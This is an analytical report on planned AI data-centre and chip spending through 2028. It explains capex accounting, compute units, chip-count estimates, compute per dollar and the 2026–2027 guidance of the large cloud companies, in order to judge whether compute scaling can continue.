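# AI compute spending to 2028: what developers' and chipmakers' plans imply for continued scaling

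## Capital spending plans and computing power: the basic terms

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation that chips can do in a given time. AI developers need a great deal of it to train their models and run them for users. Growth in compute has driven much of the progress in AI so far, and forecasts of further progress often assume that this growth will continue. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI development, projects that the world's AI compute will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, reaching ten times its March 2025 level by December 2027. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, points out that sustaining recent growth rates requires exponentially rising amounts of capital, and that the largest developers are planning projects that cost far more than their current profits. Forecasts of compute are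 therefore partly forecasts of spending, and the question is whether companies plan to spend enough to keep compute growing at its recent pace to 2028.

The evidence comes from cloud companies, chipmakers and AI developers, whose figures overlap, follow different calendars and sometimes give one name to different things.

### The path of a dollar

The main builders of AI data centres are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. They are called the cloud companies here, although Meta mostly builds for itself. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and servers account for about 60% of the total cost of owning one. Buildings, power equipment and running costs make up most of the rest.

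Cloud companies usually buy servers with Nvidia chips from firms that assemble them, such as Dell or Supermicro, which buy the chips from Nvidia. Epoch AI's notes on chip sales cite 2023 estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $270,000, including $195,000 for the chips. At those prices, chips account for about 72% of spending on a server.

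Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them, chiefly the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for the processors and a few memory makers for the fast memory beside them. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, so production cost about 25 cents per dollar of sales. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. Combining these figures gives only a rough estimate because they come from different years. By that estimate, Nvidia keeps about 54 cents of each dollar spent on servers as gross profit, and the memory makers receive at most 12 cents.

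Google buys its custom chips, called TPUs, from the chip company Broadcom, which does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Nvidia's revenue therefore doesn't include Google's spending on TPUs.

The AI developer is at the far end of the chain. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud firm CoreWeave. The cloud company pays for a server once and collects rent on it for years.

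The developer's rental bill, the cloud company's capital spending and the chipmaker's revenue all record the same computing power at different stages, so adding them together counts it two or three times. For OpenAI, figures from different stages match closely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the company's computing power at the end of 2025 in two ways. The electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, and its reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for the year gives 1.64 million. Nvidia also told investors that one AI company had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from its customers. Epoch AI thinks this company was very likely OpenAI.

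Totals can also leave out spending. Investors set up a separate company, AI XPV Platform, to supply Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of TPUs. The company borrows money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic, so a total of the five cloud companies' capital spending would normally exclude that purchase. The safest approach is to use figures from one stage of the chain, with capital spending for questions about money and chip sales for questions about computing power.

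### What counts as capital spending

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. The broad measure includes assets a company acquires through finance leases, which are long leases that accounting rules treat much like purchases. Cash capex leaves those out and counts only the cash the company pays for property and equipment.

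Microsoft (2026) gave both measures for the quarter to June 2026:

| Item | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Capex, including finance leases | 41.0 |
| Finance leases | 5.6 |
| Cash capex | 35.8 |
| Operating cash flow | 55.4 |
| Free cash flow | 19.6 |

Operating cash flow is the cash that the business generates before any investment. Free cash flow is what remains after cash capex: 55.4 minus 35.8 leaves 19.6. (The first three lines do not quite add up, presumably because Microsoft pays for some equipment in a different quarter from the one in which it arrives.)

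Epoch AI uses cash capex to compare the cloud companies' spending with the cash they take in, because a finance lease commits a company to future payments but takes little cash at signing. The broad measure, which includes finance leases, better indicates how much capacity a company is adding. It still omits operating leases, which work like ordinary rent and do not count as capex.

Whether a lease counts as a finance lease or an operating lease depends partly on accounting assumptions. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the useful life it assumes for its data centres from 15 years to 25. One test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the asset's life, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases. CFO Dive reported that the change lowered Microsoft's expected capex for calendar 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion. Microsoft said its investment plans were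 otherwise unchanged, so the difference of about $15 billion reflects lease accounting rather than a cut in investment.

The capex figures leave out large lease commitments. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the credit-rating agency Moody's had counted about $662 billion of data-centre lease commitments that had not yet begun and so were not on the companies' balance sheets.

Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over the years of its use. A company that buys $10 billion of servers with a five-year life pays the cash at once, but its yearly profit falls by only $2 billion. A cloud company can therefore report rising profits while its free cash flow shrinks towards zero. Short-lived assets reduce profits sooner than buildings do, and roughly two thirds of Microsoft's capex in the June quarter went on such assets, mainly processors.

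### Units of computing power

Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Amazon's Trainium2 chip, rated at 1,299 trillion, is about two thirds of an H100-equivalent, and one chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 system is about two and a half. Memory, networking and software determine how much of the rated speed a developer gets in practice.

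Compute figures also differ depending on whether they count chips sold or chips in use, because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running at that point if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two.

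The other common unit is the gigawatt (GW), one billion watts, which measures a data centre by the electricity it can draw. It has at least three meanings:

- **Chips alone.** Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses this one when it estimates that chips worth more than 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 GW.
- **IT power.** This adds the rest of the computing equipment, such as server components and networking.
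- **Whole-site power.** This adds cooling and electrical losses, and in Epoch AI's model comes to between 1.1 and 1.7 times IT power.

Epoch AI thinks the 1.9 GW that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025 is most likely IT power. If it were whole-site power, the estimate of OpenAI's computing power would drop from 1.7 million H100-equivalents to just over 1 million.

A gigawatt also does not correspond to a fixed amount of computing. In Epoch AI's model, an H100 needs 1,453 watts of IT power and a GB200 chip needs 2,090 watts. A gigawatt of H100s provides about 690,000 H100-equivalents, while a gigawatt of GB200s provides about 1.2 million. The computing power implied by a 2028 plan stated in gigawatts therefore depends on which chips are used.

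### How firmly a plan binds

Companies and journalists use the word "plan" for anything from a signed contract to a hope.

Signed leases and cloud contracts are the most binding commitments. Anthropic has committed to lease its TPU systems for five years, and investors have committed $34.5 billion of debt based on its lease payments. The data-centre firm Fluidstack has taken an initial ten-year lease at Lake Mariner, one of the sites for Anthropic's build-out. If a tenant stops paying, it defaults on the contract, and lenders and guarantors can enforce their claims.

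Purchase commitments are contractual promises to buy chips, capacity or power, and their strength depends on whether the buyer can cancel or postpone. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Nvidia had commitments of $390 billion, part of a total of $540 billion to suppliers and customers.

Annual guidance, a company's own public forecast, ranks third because it creates no obligation to spend. Microsoft began its July 2026 earnings call with the usual notice that it accepts no duty to update its forecasts. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, later said that if demand weakened, the company would slow processor purchases first, because processors are the largest part of the spending and have relatively short lead times. For the year in progress, guidance may predict spending better than a contract, since managers know what they have ordered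 and what they expect to add. Guidance can also be too low. Microsoft reported revenue and operating income above its own expectations for the June 2026 quarter, even after adjusting for one-off items.

A letter of intent sets out terms that two companies hope to turn into a contract, and either can usually withdraw. A stated ambition commits them to even less. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe their TPU financing for Anthropic as the start of a platform for more than 20 GW of deployments through 2028, but the first transaction covers just over 1 GW.

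Some ambitions do become contracts. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and by August 2026 Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt financing the build-out. But that was one developer in a year when its revenue was growing rapidly, which is weak evidence for counting every other announcement in full. The distinction between ambitions and contracts matters most for 2028, because no large cloud company appears to have published formal guidance for that year, so any total has to come from contracts, ambitions or extrapolation.

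### Fiscal years

A company's fiscal year may differ from the calendar year. Nvidia's ends in late January and is named for the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ended on January 25, 2026 (Nvidia, 2026), so fiscal 2028 will end in January 2028. The fiscal 2028 outlook reported in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) is therefore almost entirely about calendar 2027.

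Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its fiscal 2028 will run from July 2027 to June 2028. The two companies' "fiscal 2028" will share only about seven months. Microsoft also gives some capex guidance for calendar years, including the $175 billion for 2026. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta report on the calendar year. Each Oracle quarter spans two calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assigns it to the one it overlaps most.

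### Two meanings of continued scaling

"Continued scaling" can mean that the world's AI computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, or that the computing power used by the leading developers does. The leading developers' computing power matters more directly for the most capable models. It can grow faster than the world's total for some years, because these developers still use only part of that total.

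Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceX's xAI unit. The total is about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the chips in operation if installation takes one quarter and 51% if it takes two. The remaining chips serve smaller developers, run advertising and recommendation systems, and have many other uses.

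A developer can grow by renting a larger share of existing capacity as well as by waiting for new chips. Epoch AI illustrates the limit to growing by taking a larger share with an example in which two developers together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If all five developers grew at that pace from their end-2025 total, they would be using every AI chip in the world sometime between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

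Even if planned spending is too low to keep world compute growing on trend, the leading developers could stay on their own trend for a few years by taking a larger share of AI chips from other users. Once they can no longer increase their share, their compute can grow only as fast as total supply. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require AI capex to more than double every year, Epoch AI estimates, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

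## How fast AI computing power has grown and what a dollar buys

Whether planned spending can keep AI compute on trend depends on how fast compute has been growing and how much more of it a dollar buys each year. Most public estimates of both come from Epoch AI, and several use its database of chip sales. An error in that database would affect more than one trend, so agreement between the trends is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

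### The measured trends

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
| Capacity added each quarter, October 2026 estimate | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Capacity added each quarter, January 2026 estimate | 3.3× | 7 months | since 2022 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3× | 7 months | since August 2024 |
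| Compute per dollar spent on chips | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 2023 to 2025 |

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train one model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for the top five language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. The 90% confidence interval is four to six times a year. Over three years, fourfold annual growth compounds to 64-fold and sixfold to 216-fold. The estimate is less certain for the latest years because Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 operations.

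Training compute has grown faster than chip production because developers put more chips into each run, train for longer and buy better chips. Training compute has grown fivefold a year and its cost about 3.5-fold, so a training dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before, close to the 1.49 in the table for chips. No training run can take a growing share of the world's chips indefinitely, so spending plans are better compared with added capacity than with training compute.

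Capacity added is the combined computing power of the AI chips sold in a quarter. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter.

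That lull now seems to be over. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026, as Shilov reported. Google's supplier Broadcom also shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models. One strong quarter does not rule out a slower trend, but it makes a pause a more likely explanation for the earlier weak figures.

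In January 2026 Epoch AI had estimated that the capacity added was growing 3.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That estimate is higher mainly because it comes from a single exponential trend fitted to quarterly sales since 2022, which include the surge of 2023. Missing data may also have raised it slightly, since the series includes only Nvidia and Google before 2024, though other makers accounted for less than 10% of production when they were added.

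The newer rate of 2.5 times a year is below the entire confidence interval of the older estimate, so the choice of starting year matters more here than statistical error. It also makes a large difference to forecasts, because computing power would grow about 6-fold over two years at 2.5 times a year and about 11-fold at 3.3. The lower rate is the better baseline for judging spending plans, because the 2023 surge started from a very small market and would be hard to repeat.

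The computing power of the largest single data centre has also grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, but the match is a coincidence because the two figures come from different data. Epoch AI estimates each site's power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, then converts it to computing power using the efficiency of the chips the owner is likely to have installed. The largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. By November the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million, which is close to the trend line.

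Only ten record-holding observations support that trend. When Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and dates to reflect uncertainty, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Epoch AI also expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so the record will probably fall below the trend for a while. That would not necessarily delay training. Developers can link several sites for one run, although this is still uncommon, and they often use only part of a large site.

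### Yearly additions and the total stock

The stock of computing power is everything sold to date, less whatever owners have retired, and it can grow at a different rate from annual additions. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. The figures below, in millions of H100-equivalents, apply those two rates to a stock of about 20 million at the end of 2025 and ignore retirements. The last two rows are illustrations, not forecasts.

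| Year | Added in the year | Stock at year-end | Growth in stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9× |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026, if additions grow 2.5× | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2026, if additions stay flat | 13.3 | 33 | 1.7× |

The stock of AI computing power grew faster than annual additions in 2025 because additions had surged from a low base, so the existing stock was small compared with what was being added. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth rate will approach the same figure. If additions stop growing, the stock will still expand, but its growth rate will fall each year.

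A year's capital spending buys the computing capacity added that year, so its growth should be compared with the 2.5-fold trend in capacity added, not with the tripling of the stock. Forecasts of total compute should be compared with growth in the stock. AI 2027 forecasts 2.25-fold yearly growth in the stock, which companies could achieve for a year or so with much slower growth in what they buy.

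### How revenue becomes a chip count

Chipmakers seldom publish how many AI chips they sell, so most counts start from revenue. Nvidia splits its reported data-centre revenue into computing and networking. Epoch AI takes the computing part, subtracts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services, and uses remarks from earnings calls to divide the rest among chip models. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For example, B200 sales of about $19.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025, at $37,000 a chip, come to 521,000 chips, or 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

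Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell count was about 15% too low, but its Hopper count was too high, which partly offset the error. If each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, Huang's numbers give a total about 8% higher than the model's.

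Counts of other companies' chips are less secure:

- **Google.** Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue comes from Google, and then works out a price per TPU from the cost of its parts plus a profit margin of around 60%. It puts the newest TPU in its data at about $12,000, while one semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000. At the lower price the same spending would have bought 50% more chips.
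- **Amazon.** Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, using evidence from two large data centres and assumptions about their share of the total. Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million, so the first estimate was 1.8 times too high.
- **Huawei.** Estimates of its 2025 output run from 200,000 chips, by the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, by SemiAnalysis.

Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90% interval of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Growth rates are more reliable than levels because a constant error doesn't affect them. For example, if an assumed price is 10% too high every year, the chip count is too low by the same proportion every year, so its growth rate is unchanged. Errors distort growth when they change over time, such as when analysts misjudge a new chip generation's price or share of sales. That happened to some extent in 2025,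 when Blackwell took over.

### Spending growth and compute per dollar

One identity connects money to computing power:

growth in capacity added = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

If spending doubles and a dollar buys 30% more compute, the capacity added is 2.6 times as large. This calculation is exact only if spending, compute per dollar and capacity added all refer to the same purchases. Analysts often combine the cloud companies' total capex with worldwide chip sales, and any mismatch between the two then distorts their estimate of compute per dollar.

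Performance per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year (Rahman, 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*), and Epoch AI was still using that figure in May 2026. The gain in 2025 was larger. The cloud companies' capex grew about 1.7-fold and the capacity they added grew about 2.7-fold, which implies that compute per dollar rose about 1.6-fold. At the historical rate of 1.3, the same rise in spending would have increased capacity added only 2.2-fold.

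A newer estimate from Epoch AI narrows the gap. It divides the combined performance of all the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, so popular chips count for more than rare ones. On this measure, compute per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar was 23% higher for chips bought in 2024 than in 2023, and 91% higher for chips bought in 2025 than in 2024.

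The main cause was a change in what customers bought. Blackwell chips rose from about 6% of chip spending in 2024 to about 66% in 2025, and the GB200 version provided about 1.75 times as much computing power per dollar as an H100. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market under US export rules, gave about a third of an H100's performance per dollar. Its share of chip spending fell from about 10% in 2024 to 3% in 2025, when the US banned its sale. Google also bought ten times as much of its cheap TPU v6e as in the year before. Part of that chip's advantage comes from Epoch AI's method, which prices it at what Google pays Broadcom, while the price of an H100 includes Nvidia's much larger profit margin.

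The 91% gain is too large to fit the identity, mostly because of number formats. AI chips can process numbers of different lengths, such as 16, 8 or 4 bits, and run faster with shorter ones. H100-equivalents compare speeds at 8 bits, while Epoch AI's price study multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers used. The two methods usually give similar results, because halving the length usually doubles the speed. They differ for Nvidia's GB300, probably because it is especially fast at 4 bits. That chip, which accounted for a third of all chip spending in 2025, counts as about 2.5 H100s at 8 bits but as nearly 3.9 in the price study, at Epoch AI's price of $43,000.

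Counting the GB300 at 8 bits reduces the 2025 gain in computing power per dollar from 91% to about 67%. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to chip spending of about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars, a 1.63-fold increase. Multiplying this by the 1.67-fold gain per dollar gives 2.7, which matches the measured growth in chip capacity added in 2025.

The same figures suggest that the share of capex spent on chips changed little that year. Before adjusting for inflation, chip spending grew just under 1.7-fold, about as much as the cloud companies' capex. The comparison is rough, because other companies also buy chips and cloud companies also build ordinary data centres. In a year when builders fill sites they paid for earlier with chips, the chip share would rise and capacity would grow faster than total capex.

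Timing can also distort the result, because Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, before the cloud company takes delivery and books the cost. A constant delay would not affect growth rates, but one that lengthens or shortens by a few weeks can noticeably change a single year's figures, because when quarterly additions grow 2.5-fold a year, each quarter is about 26% larger than the last.

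Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 1.6 in 2025, largely because of a single change of chip generation. Projecting that rate forward would assume an equally large step every year. From early 2023 to mid-2024, with no such change under way, performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year. The older estimate of 30% a year looks somewhat low, since it falls outside the newer estimate's interval. Counting 8-bit operations, growth averaged roughly 43% a year over 2024 and 2025, so a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year seems reasonable for planning.

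To keep added capacity growing 2.5 times a year, spending would have to grow about 1.9 times a year if compute per dollar improves by 30% annually, and about 1.7 times if it improves by 49%.

### The cost of a gigawatt

Chips are less than half the cost of putting computing power into use. In its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI adds $0.9 billion a year in running costs to the $38 billion up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt site. Epoch AI models a US site with one gigawatt of IT power, Nvidia GB200 systems throughout and all its electricity from the grid. To compare one-off and yearly costs, the model charges about 24 cents a year for each dollar spent on servers and networking and 13 cents for each dollar spent on buildings. That brings the total yearly cost to $8.5 billion, 60% of it for servers. Working backwards from those figures gives a rough breakdown of the up-front cost:

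| Part of the site | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Servers | 21 |
| Networking | 3 |
| Buildings, cooling, power equipment and other works | 14 |
| Total | 38 |

A gigawatt of IT power supports about 480,000 GB200 chips. The servers therefore cost about $44,000 per chip, at the low end of the $44,000 to $49,000 that SemiAnalysis estimates buyers pay. The whole site costs about $32,000 up front per H100-equivalent, including about $15,000 for the chip.

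Electricity costs only about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the yearly cost, at Epoch AI's assumed price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and average utilisation of 71%. The life of the equipment matters much more. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if servers and networking last three years, and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven.

Chips that do more work per watt also lower the cost of buildings and power equipment per unit of computing power. The $14 billion of buildings and power equipment would come to about $20,000 per H100-equivalent at a site filled with H100s, but under $12,000 at one filled with GB200s. More efficient chips can therefore improve a whole site's compute per dollar even when chip prices rise in line with chip speed.

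Published estimates of the cost per gigawatt differ partly because they use different definitions. Epoch AI earlier estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of whole-site power, because a gigawatt of whole-site power supports fewer servers. A separate breakdown by the research firm Bernstein, described in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, implies a total of a little over $30 billion, with close to a third going to mechanical and electrical systems. An announced budget divided by an announced number of gigawatts can therefore look cheap or expensive depending on whether the company counts all the power entering the site. On-site power generation, which Epoch AI's model leaves out, would add to the cost.

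### When prices rise but compute does not

If a component becomes more expensive, spending rises and compute per dollar falls by the same factor, so the capacity added does not change. This currently matters most for memory.

Memory's share of chip component costs rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The share for packaging, which joins the processor to the memory, fell from 19% to 15%, and the processor's share stayed at 13–14%. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

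Higher prices explain only part of memory's growing share of component costs, because newer chips also carry more memory. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200. Component spending grew about 2.4 times while the capacity added grew about 2.7 times, so the components for one H100-equivalent became slightly cheaper in 2025. Memory's growing share shows how exposed chip costs are to memory prices, but it does not measure how much those prices have risen.

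The effect of higher memory prices on chip prices depends on how chip designers pass them on. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. If memory is 63% of that, or about $4,000, a 50% rise in memory prices adds $2,000 to the cost of the chip. Nvidia could pass on only that $2,000, which would raise a $37,000 price by about 5%. But to keep a gross margin of 75%, it would have to raise the price by four dollars for every extra dollar of cost. The price would then rise by about $8,000, or 22%, with no improvement in the chip's speed.

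In April 2026, before its change in lease accounting, Microsoft expected capex of $190 billion for the calendar year and attributed $25 billion of that to higher component prices, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Without those increases, the same equipment and buildings would have cost $165 billion, so each dollar bought about 13% less. The $25 billion covers components in general, not only the memory on AI chips, and Microsoft also buys ordinary memory and storage for its other servers.

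If every buyer faced an increase of that size, compute per dollar would improve by about 29% that year instead of 49%. The slowdown would last only one year, even if prices stayed high. If prices fell back as memory makers expanded production, compute per dollar would improve faster than usual.

Higher prices also make a rising share of capex for chips a less reliable sign of faster growth in capacity. In the quarter to September 2026, about three quarters of Microsoft's $45.2 billion of capex went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, up from about two thirds in the quarter before. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* notes that this spending included higher memory and storage costs, so some of the shift may have added no computing power.

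### Useful output and raw compute

H100-equivalents measure how many calculations a chip can do, but the speed at which it reads from memory can also limit its work for users. A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read from memory the model's parameters and a stored record of the session so far. When that reading takes longer than the arithmetic, the processor has to wait for data, so a faster processor would not speed up the answer.

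AI agents make memory especially important because their sessions are long. The stored record grows with the session and takes up more of the chip's fast memory, leaving less for other data. According to SemiAnalysis, operators have to move part of the record efficiently to slower memory or disks to keep the service fast. Large models also run across many chips at once, so the speed of the links between chips matters too.

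Recent chips have improved more in these respects than in rated speed. The H200 has 76% more memory than the H100, according to Epoch AI, but counts as one H100-equivalent because its rated speed is the same. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which measures how well chips run trained models. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as calculations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

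Epoch AI combined the index with its data on chip sales and found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw compute could support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Some of the extra spending on memory paid for this improvement, because more memory per chip raises useful output even though it adds no H100-equivalents. Paying more for the same memory doesn't raise output.

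If raw compute fell below its trend, AI services would therefore be limited less than the H100-equivalent figures imply, at least while chips keep improving in this way. The result covers one year and one kind of work, so it is a weak basis for a long-term growth rate. It also provides little evidence about large training runs, which process many tokens in parallel and depend more on raw calculating speed.

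## What the large cloud companies plan to spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital assets in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Alphabet and Microsoft have told investors that spending will rise in 2027, but none of the four appears to have given a dollar figure for that year.

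### Guidance for 2026 and statements about 2027

All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Recent spending | 2026 guidance | Statement about 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 66.1 more in the year to June 2026 than in the year before | about 220 | None known |
| Alphabet | 91.4 in 2025; 132.0 in January–September 2026 | 195–205 | Capex will rise significantly |
| Microsoft | 45.2 in July–September 2026; 34.9 a year earlier | about 170 | Capex will grow in the year to June 2027 |
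| Meta | 34.9 in July–September 2026 | 135–145 | None known |

The total excludes Oracle, whose fiscal year runs from June to May and so straddles two calendar years. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, gave the $170 billion figure on the company's October earnings call, according to *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). Amazon's $220 billion is less certain because it comes only from EconoTimes' tally. An increase is consistent with Amazon's July figures, from which CFO Dive reported a $66.1 billion rise in spending on property and equipment.

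Alphabet's capex was $91.4 billion in 2025, according to Rallies' *Alphabet Forecasts 97% CapEx Surge to $175–185B for AI Buildout, Shares Fall*, and the middle of its 2026 guidance range is 2.2 times that. Its quarterly capex rose from $27.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when it equaled 40% of revenue, according to figures compiled by Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Alphabet must spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to meet its guidance. Even the low end would be its largest quarterly increase of the year in dollars, so a small shortfall would not be surprising.

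Several news reports put Alphabet's 2027 capex at $300 billion, which is probably an analysts' estimate. Gerut (2026) wrote in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that capex "is expected" to reach $300 billion, without naming who expects it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026), attributed a figure above $300 billion to the company. But the same article reports that Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said only that capex would increase significantly in 2027 and that details would come with the fourth-quarter results. She would have had less reason to postpone the details if Alphabet had already published a number.

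Microsoft's statement covers a different period, fiscal 2027, which runs from July 2026 to June 2027. Hood said in July that capex for that year "will grow year-over-year given demand signals across our portfolio". Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the first quarter and expects to spend more than $50 billion in the second. According to AlphaSense's summary of the October call, spending should accelerate in the first half of calendar 2027, as delayed capacity arrives and the company buys more processors. This implies more than $95 billion in that half and more than $190 billion for the fiscal year.

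Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in July that the company had added another gigawatt of power capacity in the quarter and was on track to roughly double its overall capacity in two years, which is growth of about 41% a year. Computing power would grow faster, since newer chips do more work per watt.

If the four companies kept spending at their pace from the end of 2026, the total would be a rough minimum for 2027. The table below (in billions of dollars) is an illustration, not a forecast.

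| Company | Last quarter of 2026 | Same pace for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | 63–73 | 252–292 |
| Microsoft | 50 | 200 |
| Meta | 38–48 | 152–192 |
| Amazon | 55 | 220 |
| Total | 206–226 | 824–904 |

Alphabet's figure is the amount remaining for the quarter under its guidance, and Microsoft's is the lower limit Hood gave. Meta's figure assumes that it spent no more in the first quarter than the $31.1 billion it spent in the second. Amazon's figure is a quarter of its annual guidance, which probably understates how fast it will be spending at the end of the year.

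On these assumptions, the four companies would spend 14% to 22% more in 2027 than in 2026 even if their quarterly spending rose no further. Alphabet would need to spend only 3% to 19% above its implied year-end pace to reach the analysts' estimate of $300 billion. That estimate is therefore plausible, though it isn't company guidance.

Contracts extend further into the future than these statements. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's October filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031, more than five times its planned capex for 2026. This total can't be converted into capex for 2027 or 2028, because the payments are spread over many years and a commitment to buy capacity or services may not count as capital spending. But it suggests that Alphabet is planning for more than one year of heavy investment.

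### Why the companies' figures are hard to compare

The companies treat finance leases differently. Suppose each signed a ten-year finance lease on a data centre worth $10 billion:

- **Microsoft** would add the full $10 billion to capex when the lease began, as Hood explained in Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).
- **Meta** counts principal payments on finance leases, so it would add an average of about $1 billion a year.
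- **Alphabet**'s quarterly figures are purchases of property and equipment, so the lease would add nothing.

Counting Microsoft's cash purchases instead of its capex changes the comparison between companies more than it changes the total. In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft's capex was $45.2 billion, including $7.4 billion of finance leases, but it paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment. Alphabet's lead over Microsoft that quarter was about $6 billion in capex and $12 billion in cash. Over the last two quarters, cash purchases came to 87% of Microsoft's capex. At that ratio, its $170 billion for 2026 would be about $148 billion in cash, which would lower the four-company total by only 3%, to roughly $700 billion to $720 billion.

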